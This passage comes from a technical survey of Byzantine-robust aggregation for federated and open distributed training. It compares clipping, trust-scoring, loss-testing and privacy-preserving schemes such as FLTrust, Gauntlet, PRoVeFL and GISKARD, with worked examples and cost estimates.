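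Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, it shortens the 18 longest updates. ARC takes O(nd + n log n) operations and raises the κ of the aggregation rule that follows it by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which is 0.25 in this example.

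The benefit was large when clients had very different data. Allouah and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with 17 clients, one of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet concentration of 0.075. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the best accuracy reached during training for each. Without an attacker, averaging reached 70% accuracy.

| Rule | Without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
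| Trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Every run also used nearest-neighbour mixing, which takes n²d operations, so the results give little evidence of how ARC would perform in a linear-time defence. ARC's advantage depended on a good starting model. On handwritten digits, the advantage disappeared when the initial parameters were five times their usual size. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which should favour ARC, but Allouah and colleagues tested only image classifiers trained from scratch.

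### Giving every update the same length

*Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents Fed-NGA, which divides each update by its length, so that all have length one, and then averages them, weighted by the amount of data each client has. This takes O(nd) operations and has no limit to tune. The server can also process updates one at a time and discard each one afterwards.

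In the five-client example with equal weights, the result is (0.39, 0.39). It points within 4 degrees of the honest average, but it is about 40% shorter than it would be without the attacker.

The convergence theorem links the tolerable number of attackers to how far honest clients disagree. If every client's true gradient lies within an angle φ of the overall gradient, the honest share of the data must exceed

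1/(1 + cos φ).

The honest share must exceed one half when the data are identical (φ = 0), two thirds when φ is 60 degrees, and 85% when φ is 80 degrees, and the theorem gives no guarantee when φ is 90 degrees.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that the remaining error can shrink to zero even with heterogeneous data, but this result depends heavily on their assumption about angles. If all the clients' gradients stay within a fixed angle below 90 degrees of the overall gradient, they must all be zero wherever the overall gradient is zero. Training the best model for the group further on any one client's data would then leave it unchanged. Hospitals with different patients, for example, are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

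### Centred clipping

Centred clipping, which Gorbunov and colleagues used for training without a central server, limits each update's distance from a reference point instead of its length. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use the previous round's aggregate as the reference, v, and replace it with

v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖).

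Here τ is the clipping radius. The server can repeat the step with the new v, but one pass was often enough in the paper's experiments.

Suppose v = (2, 2) and τ = 3 in the five-client example. The four honest updates are within τ of v. The Byzantine update differs from v by (−10, −10), which the server shortens to (−2.12, −2.12). The new aggregate is (1.58, 1.78), with a bias of 0.64.

If the server makes one pass with a radius chosen in advance, it can clip each update as it arrives, add it to a running sum and discard it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it then needs memory for the sum, the reference and the incoming update, but not for 1.4 terabytes of stored updates. In rounds of ordinary size, this memory saving is more useful than the reduction from n²d to nd operations.

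Gorbunov and colleagues note that repeated centred clipping approaches the plain average as the radius τ grows and the geometric median as τ shrinks. Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy changed little for radii from 0.1 to 1,000. A radius of 1,000 probably clipped almost nothing, so the stable accuracy may be due more to a weak attack than to the clipping rule.

### What centred clipping guarantees

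The original theorem applies when at most 10% of clients are Byzantine. After enough passes, it limits the expected squared bias to 4,000 × (f/n) × ρ², where f/n is the fraction of Byzantine clients and ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. At 10%, this bound allows a bias of 20ρ, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove a much better bound. They show that centred clipping is equivalent to minimizing the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to τ and only linearly beyond it. It then tolerates any Byzantine share δ below one half, with

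κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

With 10% Byzantine clients, κ is 1, within the range for Multi-Krum. It rises to 4 at 20% and about 14 at 30%. However, the radius in the proof depends on the average and spread of the honest updates, which the server doesn't know. Wang and colleagues estimate both with coordinate-wise medians, so the server has to keep all the updates and loses the memory advantage.

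They also show that obvious outliers always leave some bias if they pull in the same direction, because clipping shortens them without removing them. Their formula gives a squared bias of δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest variance. This factor equals f/(n − 2f), the lowest worst-case κ that any rule can have, so the bias does not imply a poor worst-case guarantee. But a rule can do better against outliers this obvious by discarding them.

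Their own rule ignores every update beyond the radius. With 5 Byzantine clients among 20 on MNIST, its lowest accuracy over six attacks was 95.0%, while the Huber rule fell to 9.8% when attackers flipped bits. But with 7 attackers using small coordinated shifts, the Huber rule did better, at 94.3% compared with 91.5%. Such shifts stay inside the radius, so their rule does not discard them.

The CIFAR10 results raise doubts about the setup. Under inner-product manipulation, the Huber rule reached 11% accuracy with 2 Byzantine clients among 25 but 42% with 4, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The attack used larger updates when there were fewer attackers, but the extra size should not matter beyond the radius, so the estimated radius or the starting point may have contributed to the failure.

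In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) show that centred clipping has a more general weakness. It checks only an update's distance from a predictable reference point, not its direction, and an attack that exploits this lowered accuracy by up to 33%. They propose processing clients in partly random groups, which makes the reference point harder to predict and requires the same order of computation.

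### Small errors over many rounds

Clipping limits the damage in one round, but small errors can add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds has a lasting error, because attackers can hide a small, consistent shift within the noise of honest updates. The result applies to TinyGuard as well as to Krum and the medians.

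Their remedy is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients,

m = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × previous m.

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise largely cancels, while a consistent shift remains and becomes easier to limit. The server does no extra work, but each client must store another d numbers between rounds. The method therefore suits hospitals that take part in every round better than phones that the server may pick only once. The proof also requires the same clients to be Byzantine throughout.

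Picking only a few clients per round is also risky because Byzantine clients may occasionally form a majority of those picked. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack in which they behave honestly until they have a majority, then try to push the model back to its starting point. None of the robust rules tested withstood this attack without clipping. Training converged with clipping because it limited how far even a majority could move the model in one round.

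## Scoring each update against something the server trusts

A server with some clean data of its own can measure how well each client's update agrees with that data, instead of relying on summary statistics. It scores each client separately, so the work still grows with n rather than n². This approach also doesn't require a majority of clients to be honest.

### FLTrust step by step

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a "root dataset" of about 100 clean examples. Each round then works as follows:

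1. While the clients train, the server trains the same model on the root data for the same number of steps. This gives it an update of its own, g₀.
2. For each client's update uᵢ, it computes the cosine similarity with g₀, cᵢ = (uᵢ·g₀) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖g₀‖).
3. It replaces negative values with zero. The result, tᵢ, is the client's trust score.
4. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

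aggregate = Σ tᵢ × (‖g₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) × uᵢ / Σ tᵢ.

Suppose the server's own update is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3, and the clients are the five from the Krum example.

| Update | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 | (2.68, 1.34) |
| u₂ = (2, 2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | (2.12, 2.12) |
| u₃ = (3, 2) | 0.94 | 0.94 | (2.50, 1.66) |
| u₄ = (1, 4) | 0.92 | 0.92 | (0.73, 2.91) |
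| u₅ = (−8, −8) | −0.99 | 0 | (−2.12, −2.12) |

The weighted average is (2.01, 2.01). Its bias is 0.24, about the same as Krum's. The aggregate is never longer than g₀ and never points against it, however many clients are Byzantine. If every trust score is zero, the formula divides by zero, so the server should skip the round.

Cao and colleagues tested what each step contributes on handwritten digits, with 20 of the 100 clients malicious. The full method had an error rate of 5% without an attack. Keeping negative scores raised this to 28%. Without rescaling, an attack with enlarged updates raised the error rate to 94%. Training on the root data alone gave an error rate of 21%, so including the clients' updates still helped.

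FLTrust also needs little memory, because the server can process the updates one at a time once it has g₀.

### How well FLTrust withstands attacks

The next table gives error rates on CIFAR10, again with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

| Rule | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% |
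| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% |

Results on the other five datasets were similar, and backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time. On one version of the digits task, FLTrust still worked when 90% of clients were malicious.

The attacks included an adaptive one, in which the attackers knew g₀ and every honest update. But they searched for harmful updates by trying only 100 random directions per malicious client, in networks some of which had 100,000 or more parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

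An attacker might be able to earn more trust than honest clients do. In a large model, noisy honest updates may have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the server's equally noisy update, g₀. An attacker who knows g₀ can send an update at 45 degrees to it, which has a cosine of 0.71 and so gets seven times the weight. Twenty such attackers among 100 clients would hold 64% of the total weight and could push the model far in a direction perpendicular to g₀. The tests used small classifiers, so they don't settle whether this would work on a language model.

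The convergence theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss (a single bowl-shaped valley), which neural networks do not have. Its error bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 100 times as many root examples for the same bound.

### Testing what an update does to the loss

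The server can instead apply each update to the model and see whether the loss, its measure of error, falls on trusted data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score a client's gradient u by

f₀(w) − f₀(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where w stands for the current parameters, γ for the step size and f₀ for the loss on a few trusted examples. The last term is a small penalty on long updates. The server draws the examples only after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to them. It then drops the b lowest-scoring updates, with b at least f, and averages the rest.

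Byzantine updates may survive only if they score well. The best update overall scores at least as high as the best honest one, the second best at least as high as the second-best honest one, and so on. The proof therefore needs only one honest client. However, its error bound gets looser when the server drops more updates than there are Byzantine clients. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, dropping 20 updates instead of 10 makes the bound's noise term about 14 times larger.

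In tests on CIFAR10, 12 of 20 clients sent copies of a reversed gradient. Zeno was the only rule that avoided divergence, while plain averaging, the median and Krum all failed.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose b. The server ranks the clients' models by loss on trusted data, then averages them in one at a time, starting with the best, until the loss stops falling. When 8 of 10 clients trained on wrong labels and the data was mildly heterogeneous, FedGreed averaged 83% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST during the attack, while none of the five other rules exceeded 2%.

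### Why linear work can still be expensive

A forward pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Testing one client's update to a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens of trusted text therefore takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Testing updates from 100 clients takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶, about 135 times as many as Krum takes to compare every pair of updates.

| Method, 100 clients | Operations, full updates | Operations, adapter updates |
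|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| FLTrust, one training step | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Loss test of 5 clients | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Loss test of every client | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| FedGreed, worst case | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

These are estimates from operation counts. Adapters barely speed up a loss test, because the server still has to run the whole model for every client. On the accelerator assumed earlier, testing every client's update takes 140 seconds, which is tolerable for full updates because they take 19 minutes to arrive. A hundred adapter updates arrive in 0.7 seconds, so the loss test becomes by far the slowest part of the server's work.

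Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that Zeno needs less computation than Krum. With 20 clients and 4 test images, they counted 84 units of work for Zeno and 190 for Krum, where one unit is about d operations for a model with d parameters. Their count assumes that testing one example takes one unit, but in a language model, testing a single token takes about one unit. Four texts of 500 tokens would therefore raise Zeno's count to 42,000. If Krum computes its distances with a matrix product, a loss test needs fewer operations than Krum only when there are more clients than test tokens.

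FLTrust avoids most of this work because the server computes one gradient and compares every client's update with it. For a small update, the fall in loss is approximately the inner product of the update with the server's negative gradient, so FLTrust's cosine similarity is a rough substitute for a loss test. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, while testing 100 clients takes 100, about 33 times as much. The saving disappears if clients take many local steps, since the server has to take as many. But the server can take them while the clients train, so they don't have to lengthen the round.

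### Testing only some of the clients

Testing 5 random clients out of 100 cuts the work by a factor of 20 but lets attackers through. With 10 Byzantine clients, the server would test none of them in 58% of rounds, and each would wait 20 rounds on average for its first test. The server therefore needs to record each client's past results and limit the damage an untested update can do. Like momentum, this approach suits clients that return round after round.

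Gauntlet is a scoring system of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Anyone could register as a client. A validator, which does the server's checking, runs these steps in each round:

1. It makes cheap checks on many clients. The update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the client must report a few of its model's parameters, which show whether its copy is out of date. Each failure multiplies part of the client's score by 0.75.
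2. It picks five clients at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on random training text.
3. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. Loss scores vary too much between rounds to compare directly, but the rankings are fairly consistent.
4. It repeats the loss test on text assigned to that client alone. An honest client's update should help more on its assigned text than on random text. A copied update should show no such difference.
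5. It combines the results into one score and selects the 15 highest-scoring clients. The system rescales their updates to equal length before averaging them.

After 20,000 rounds, the model did about as well on three benchmarks as one trained conventionally. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the tests and that a client can send one bad update before its score falls. Rescaling limits the second problem but does little about a backdoor, which may leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged. Their controlled simulations included a client with an outdated model and one that processed extra data, but no deliberate attack.

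### Open training at 72 billion parameters

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, scaled the method up to a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different clients contributed during the run, each expected to have eight or more B200 GPUs. The organisers capped the aggregate at 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 clients submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of these updates were included. The checks were much the same, but updates were now scaled relative to their median length.

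Each client trained for 20 minutes per round, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at two bits each plus their positions. This shrank each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. At that speed, sending 2 gigabytes would take over 140 seconds, so some connections must have been faster or part of the transfer must have overlapped with training.

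The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. *ImportAI 449* calls the finished model a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The run is important because people could join without approval. Earlier runs over the internet either admitted only approved participants or trained much smaller models.

| Run | Model size | Clients | Reported difficulty |
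|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor subnet 9, 2024 | 0.7 to 14 billion | open to anyone | clients hoarded models |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 approved machines | 8.3 minutes of communication per round |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | approved participants | an early version scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing |
| Gauntlet's first run, 2025 | 1.2 billion | open to anyone, 15 averaged per round | one bad update can precede detection |
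| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | open to anyone, at least 70 in total | low participation, and a late plateau in the loss |

On subnet 9, each client trained a whole model, and only the client with the best model earned a reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) attributes the hoarding to this winner-takes-all scheme and proposes paying clients in proportion to their measured contributions.

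Covenant-72B had milder problems. Participation fell short, so the organisers extended the training schedule. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving until they reduced the step size used for the aggregate by 35%. Lidin and colleagues do not attribute the plateau to an attack. The gap between 24.4 and 16.9 clients does not measure how many were dishonest either, because the cap also excluded some acceptable updates.

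The run shows that strangers can train a large model while these checks are in place. It is weaker evidence that the checks stop a determined attacker, because nobody planted attackers to test whether the validator caught them. Clients do look for weaknesses when money is at stake. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, later set up a separate contest, and participants "broke" its first scoring scheme within a day, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*.

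A pairwise rule would have added little work, although Lidin and colleagues objected in 2025 that many sophisticated robust methods add significant overhead or slow convergence. For 24 clients sending updates of 72 billion numbers each, Krum's comparisons take about 6 × 10¹³ operations, while a single loss test on 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵. A validator could run both, using the distances to catch outliers in every round and the loss tests to judge a few clients more closely.

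Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a governance dispute, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* (2026). BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans by the renamed project, Teutonic, to train a trillion-parameter model.

### When the trusted data do not match the clients' data

Trusted data is easy to get in open training runs, because they use public text and the validator can draw its tests from the same collection as the clients. In private federated learning, the operator has to find a substitute. Cao and colleagues cite Google, which asked its employees to type on its phone keyboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction. An operator could also pay people to label examples. Data collected from the internet is riskier, because an attacker may have planted some of it, and FLTrust has no protection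 against a poisoned root dataset.

Clean data can still be unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues increased the share of the root dataset drawn from a single class and measured the error rate. Both tasks have ten classes, so the dataset is balanced when that share is 10%.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, worst attack | CIFAR10, no attack | CIFAR10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
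| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate mismatch, but protection fails before ordinary accuracy does. At 60%, the CIFAR10 model looks almost normal until someone attacks it.

In the two-dimensional example, if the server's update were (3, 0) instead of (1.8, 2.4), the weight share of the honest client that sent (1, 4) would fall from 25% to 9%, and the bias would rise from 0.24 to 0.55. A hospital whose patients are missing from the root data could lose influence in the same way.

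Balanced trusted data do not solve the problem if each client's data are very uneven. Kritharakis and colleagues gave FedGreed's server 5,000 images, half of the standard test set and far more than FLTrust's 100. On Fashion-MNIST, with 3 of 10 clients adding random noise, FedGreed's accuracy was 88% when client data were mildly uneven. It fell to 19% when they were very uneven (a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1), while Multi-Krum, which uses no trusted data, reached 80%. A model trained mostly on one or two classes does badly on a balanced test, so the server can mistake an honest client for an attacker, even though the average of many such clients would be useful.

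Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to remove this mismatch in *FedGuard* by having every client train on a small batch from the server as well as on its own data. The server then compares how confidently each client's model and a reference model classify that batch. Honest clients' models should do well on it, however unusual their other data. But Byzantine clients also have the batch, so they could fit it carefully while damaging the model's behaviour on other inputs.

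Before relying on any of these methods, an operator can check whether the trusted data match the clients' data. The server runs several rounds with clients known to be honest and records every trust score or loss score. If the same clients keep scoring near zero, the trusted data probably lack examples like theirs, and the operator should add some before using the scores to exclude anyone.

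## Robust aggregation when the server may not see the updates

The rules described so far need a server that can read every client's update. Many federated systems hide these updates from the server, because an update can reveal the client's training data. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that work out whether a particular record was in that data, or reconstruct the data itself.

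The usual way to protect clients' updates is secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the combined update to the server. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the sum. If four clients hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −23, the server can compute the average, −5, but every message it receives looks random, so it cannot detect that one client's update is −23. *CQSA* (2026) points out that secure aggregation therefore limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine clients.

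A robust rule needs distances, medians or trust scores, so the participants have to calculate these from numbers that none of them may see.

### Why hidden arithmetic takes so much longer

Secret sharing is one way to calculate with hidden numbers. To share the number 5, a client picks a random slope, such as 3, and gives three parties the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14, one each. Any two parties can combine their values to recover the line and its value at x = 0, which is 5. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the number.

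Suppose a second client shares the number 2 as 2 + x, so the parties also hold 3, 4 and 5. Each party can subtract its two shares without contacting the others. The results, 5, 7 and 9, lie on the line 3 + 2x, whose value at zero is the correct difference, 3. Squaring these results gives 25, 49 and 81, which lie on a parabola, so recovering the squared difference, 9, now takes all three parties. Further multiplications need more parties, unless the parties exchange fresh shares. Comparing two hidden numbers usually takes many multiplications, because the protocol processes the numbers one bit at a time.

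Homomorphic encryption instead lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying an encrypted number by a known one requires a modular exponentiation. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) measured this at 2.9 milliseconds, 58,000 times as long as the 0.00005 milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication. Doing this once for every number in 100 adapter updates of 4.2 million numbers each would occupy a processor core for two weeks. For 100 full updates of 7 billion numbers each, it would take 64 years.

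Encryption slows pairwise rules such as Krum the most. With unencrypted updates from 100 clients, Krum's extra operations add little time because reading the updates takes longer. With encrypted updates, arithmetic takes most of the time, so the number of operations matters. Computing all distances in one matrix product does not help, because it reduces memory traffic but not the number of operations.

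### PRoVeFL: several servers and a shared random factor

PRoVeFL, the system by Kasyap and colleagues, divides the work among two or more servers. At least one must be honest, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. With Krum, a round works as follows:

1. The servers jointly create an encrypted random number r that none of them knows.
2. Each client splits its update into one part per server, multiplies every number by the encrypted r, and sends the results. It also publishes a commitment to each number, which others can use to check later calculations.
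3. For every pair of clients, each server computes the encrypted squared difference in each of its coordinates.
4. The servers jointly decrypt these squares, which are all too large by the same factor, r², and check each other's work against the commitments.
5. One server adds up the squares and finishes Krum on ordinary numbers. The common factor does not change which client has the lowest score.

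To compute the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt scaled differences between values and use the signs to sort the values. For FLTrust, they decrypt the product of each coordinate in a client's update and the matching coordinate in the trusted update.

The next table shows the traffic with two servers and a model of only 100,000 parameters.

| Clients | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
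| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.026 GB | 0.061 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.132 GB | 0.824 GB | 3.22 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.263 GB | 2.257 GB | 13.03 GB |
| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.527 GB | 5.924 GB | 26.18 GB |

FLTrust needs about 2.6 megabytes per client, and Krum needs the same amount per pair of clients. Only Krum's reported figure for 200 clients doesn't fit this pattern, and it is probably wrong, since 19,900 pairs should need about 52 gigabytes, twice the reported value.

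If traffic grows in proportion to d, Krum with 100 clients would need about 550 gigabytes of traffic for adapters of 4.2 million numbers and about 900 terabytes for full updates of 7 billion numbers. On the 10-gigabit connection assumed earlier, the full updates would take more than eight days to send, compared with 19 minutes for plain updates.

Kasyap and colleagues measured running times on a machine with 112 logical processors. To enforce a simple limit on the largest number in each update, the server took 0.76 seconds with 50 clients and 2.9 seconds with 200. Increasing the model from 100,000 to 500,000 parameters raised the time for 200 clients to only 3.5 seconds. On a model with 818,000 parameters, PRoVeFL took 1.1 seconds and the older RoFL system took 4,742 seconds.

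Krum took more than 100 seconds with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters. The trimmed mean's running time rose from 14 seconds with 50 clients to 161 seconds with 100. That is much steeper than its sorting method should cause, since the number of comparisons grows only as n(log n)². Both rules ran faster with more servers.

The true times may be much longer, because the published breakdown does not list the checks in step 4. For Krum, the protocol requires a pairing (a slow cryptographic operation) for each coordinate of every pair of clients. With 100 clients and two servers, that is about 250 million pairings per server. At a millisecond each, they would take 37 minutes even if all 112 processors shared the work perfectly. Kasyap and colleagues state that the verification work does not depend on the number of clients, but this conflicts with their description of Krum.

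### What PRoVeFL gives away

The factor r hides much less than Kasyap and colleagues claim. Their proof treats each decrypted number separately, and one number multiplied by an unknown r does look random. But r is the same for every coordinate and client, so multiplying by it doesn't change the ratios between the numbers. With the trimmed mean, the servers learn the differences between clients' updates in the coordinates they compare, up to an unknown scale factor. With FLTrust, they can divide by the trusted update, which they know, and obtain every client's complete update up to the same factor.

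A dishonest client working with a server could find r by dividing a decrypted number by the value the client sent. To prevent this, PRoVeFL adds random noise to the decrypted values. But the noise has to be small enough to preserve their order, so it leaves most ratios nearly unchanged.

Another weakness is that the commitments include no randomness. Each is gᵘ, where g is public and u is one number from the update. If u has 16 bits, anyone can recover it by trying all 65,536 possibilities. Adding random values to the commitments would fix this, but the published protocol should not be relied on to keep updates private.

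### Projecting the updates before the encrypted step

Qin and colleagues reduce the encrypted work by combining an FLTrust-style check with a random projection. They use two servers, which must follow the protocol and must not share information:

1. Each client adds a random mask to its update and sends the sum to the first server. The second server can generate the same mask from a shared seed, so neither server sees the update.
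2. The first server projects the masked update from d numbers to k. The second server projects the mask in the same way, encrypts the result and sends it to the first.
3. Together, they calculate the update's approximate length without revealing the update.
4. They also calculate its inner product with a trusted update. This needs no encryption, because the second server can subtract the mask's contribution.
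5. The second server turns the results into trust weights and sends them to the first, along with the weighted sum of the masks. The first server averages the masked updates with these weights and subtracts that sum.

Step 3 uses the identity

‖u‖² = ‖u + m‖² + ‖m‖² − 2(u + m)·m,

where m is the mask. If u = (3, 4) and m = (10, −2), the first server sees (13, 2). The formula gives 173 + 104 − 2 × 126 = 25, the squared length of u. Only the last product needs encryption, because it combines numbers held by different servers.

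The projection reduces the number of encrypted multiplications in this product from dn to kn. For a ResNet18 classifier with 11.2 million parameters, Qin and colleagues reduced the vector by a factor of 10,000, to about 1,120 numbers. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, its squared length should then be within about 11% of the true value with 99% probability. For 10 clients, the calculated time for encrypted multiplications falls from almost four days to 32 seconds on one core.

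Measured computation fell only 25- to 35-fold, probably because other work, including the projection, does not shrink. The projection matrix for ResNet18 has 12.5 billion entries, which take up 50 gigabytes at four bytes each. CountSketch would avoid storing this matrix, and it would also work on masked updates because it too is linear.

The tests used three image datasets and 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. Qin and colleagues report that accuracy stayed stable at every compression level with 40% Byzantine clients. Of the methods tested, only FLTrust and their own withstood all the attacks.

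Three limitations matter for larger models:

- Clients still send d masked numbers. At 64 bits each, an update of 7 billion numbers takes up 56 gigabytes, four times as much as a plain 16-bit update.
- The encryption uses a security parameter of 512 bits, far too short for real use. A 2,048-bit key would make each encrypted operation roughly 10 to 60 times slower.
- The servers use the same projection matrix throughout training, so a client that learned it could escape the length limit in every later round.

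The second server learns each update's length and its similarity to the trusted update, and the first server learns each client's weight. This is much less than PRoVeFL reveals.

### Private Krum with zero-order fine-tuning

Secret sharing suits Krum better than homomorphic encryption does, because each party can calculate its share of a whole distance locally. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) credits BREA as the first scheme to use secret sharing for private robust aggregation. In BREA, clients send shares of their updates to each other, calculate shares of the pairwise distances, and send those to the server. The server reconstructs the distances and runs Multi-Krum. ByzSecAgg works similarly but packs several parts of an update into each share, which reduces traffic.

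Egger and Bitar add nearest-neighbour mixing, which helps when clients have different data. The server uses the distances to choose each client's neighbours, then retrieves the sum of their updates through a protocol that hides the choice from the clients. A random mask that only the clients know hides each sum from the server. The server splits the masked sums into shares and sends them to the clients, which remove the mask and calculate shares of the distances between the sums. The server then reconstructs these distances and runs Krum or Multi-Krum on them. Privacy holds against up to z colluding clients if n is greater than both 3f and 2(z + f) and no client colludes with the server.

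The next table gives the traffic per client for 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, with z = 10 and two bytes per number. The figures come from the orders of growth and omit constant factors.

| Scheme | Order of growth | 7 billion numbers | 4.2 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | dn + n² | 1.4 TB | 0.84 GB |
| ByzSecAgg, with 30 parts per share | dn/30 + n² | 47 GB | 28 MB |
| Private mixing and Krum | dn² + n² | 140 TB | 84 GB |

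Zero-order fine-tuning removes most of this traffic because clients send only a few numbers per round. Egger and Bitar fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 15 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, and five numbers per client per round. By the formula above, each client then sends on the order of 1,000 numbers. Accuracy under small coordinated shifts was close to that of a non-private trimmed mean with mixing.

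They also trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, on very heterogeneous data. With full gradients, mixing raised Multi-Krum's lowest accuracy across four attacks from 45.5% to 60.0%. With 64 zero-order numbers per client, mixing raised it from 48.4% to 54.9%.

Egger and Bitar give no running times for the protocol. The language-model test took 20,000 rounds, and each private round needs about eight successive message exchanges. If each exchange takes half a second, the delays add up to about 22 hours.

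The server learns all pairwise distances, both before and after mixing. The privacy proof explicitly allows this, but distances reveal more when each update contains only a few numbers. If each client sends one number, the server can work out everyone's number from the distances and the final aggregate, except that it cannot tell the arrangement from its mirror image. If each client sends five, the server learns how the updates are arranged relative to one another but not the orientation of that arrangement. These numbers describe the gradient in only a few random directions, so they still reveal far less than a full update.

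### Giskard: a median without a server

Krum and the trimmed mean are hard to compute privately among thousands of parties because they need many comparisons between different parties' values. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids these comparisons by finding the coordinate-wise median through a series of yes-or-no questions. It has no central server.

For each coordinate, the protocol announces a trial value, and every party answers whether its number is at or below it. The next trial value is lower if more than half answer yes and higher otherwise. Suppose four honest parties hold 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a Byzantine party always answers yes. The search starts with the range −2 to 2. At 0, only the Byzantine party answers yes, so the search moves up. At 1, three parties answer yes, so it moves down. The search converges to 1.0, and after ten questions the remaining range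 is 0.004 wide.

Each party privately compares its number with the trial value, so the shared calculation is only a sum of zeros and ones. Small random committees, arranged in a tree, compute this sum. Each party secret-shares its answer with a committee at the bottom, which checks that the answer is zero or one, so a Byzantine party can change each count by at most one. The committees add up the answers and pass the totals up the tree, still in secret-shared form. The top committee adds random noise, reveals the noisy count and announces the next trial value.

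The protocol tolerates fewer than n/4 Byzantine parties. With 10 Byzantine parties out of 100, its guarantee corresponds to a κ of 4.5 plus a small rounding error, before accounting for the noise. This κ is within the range for Krum.

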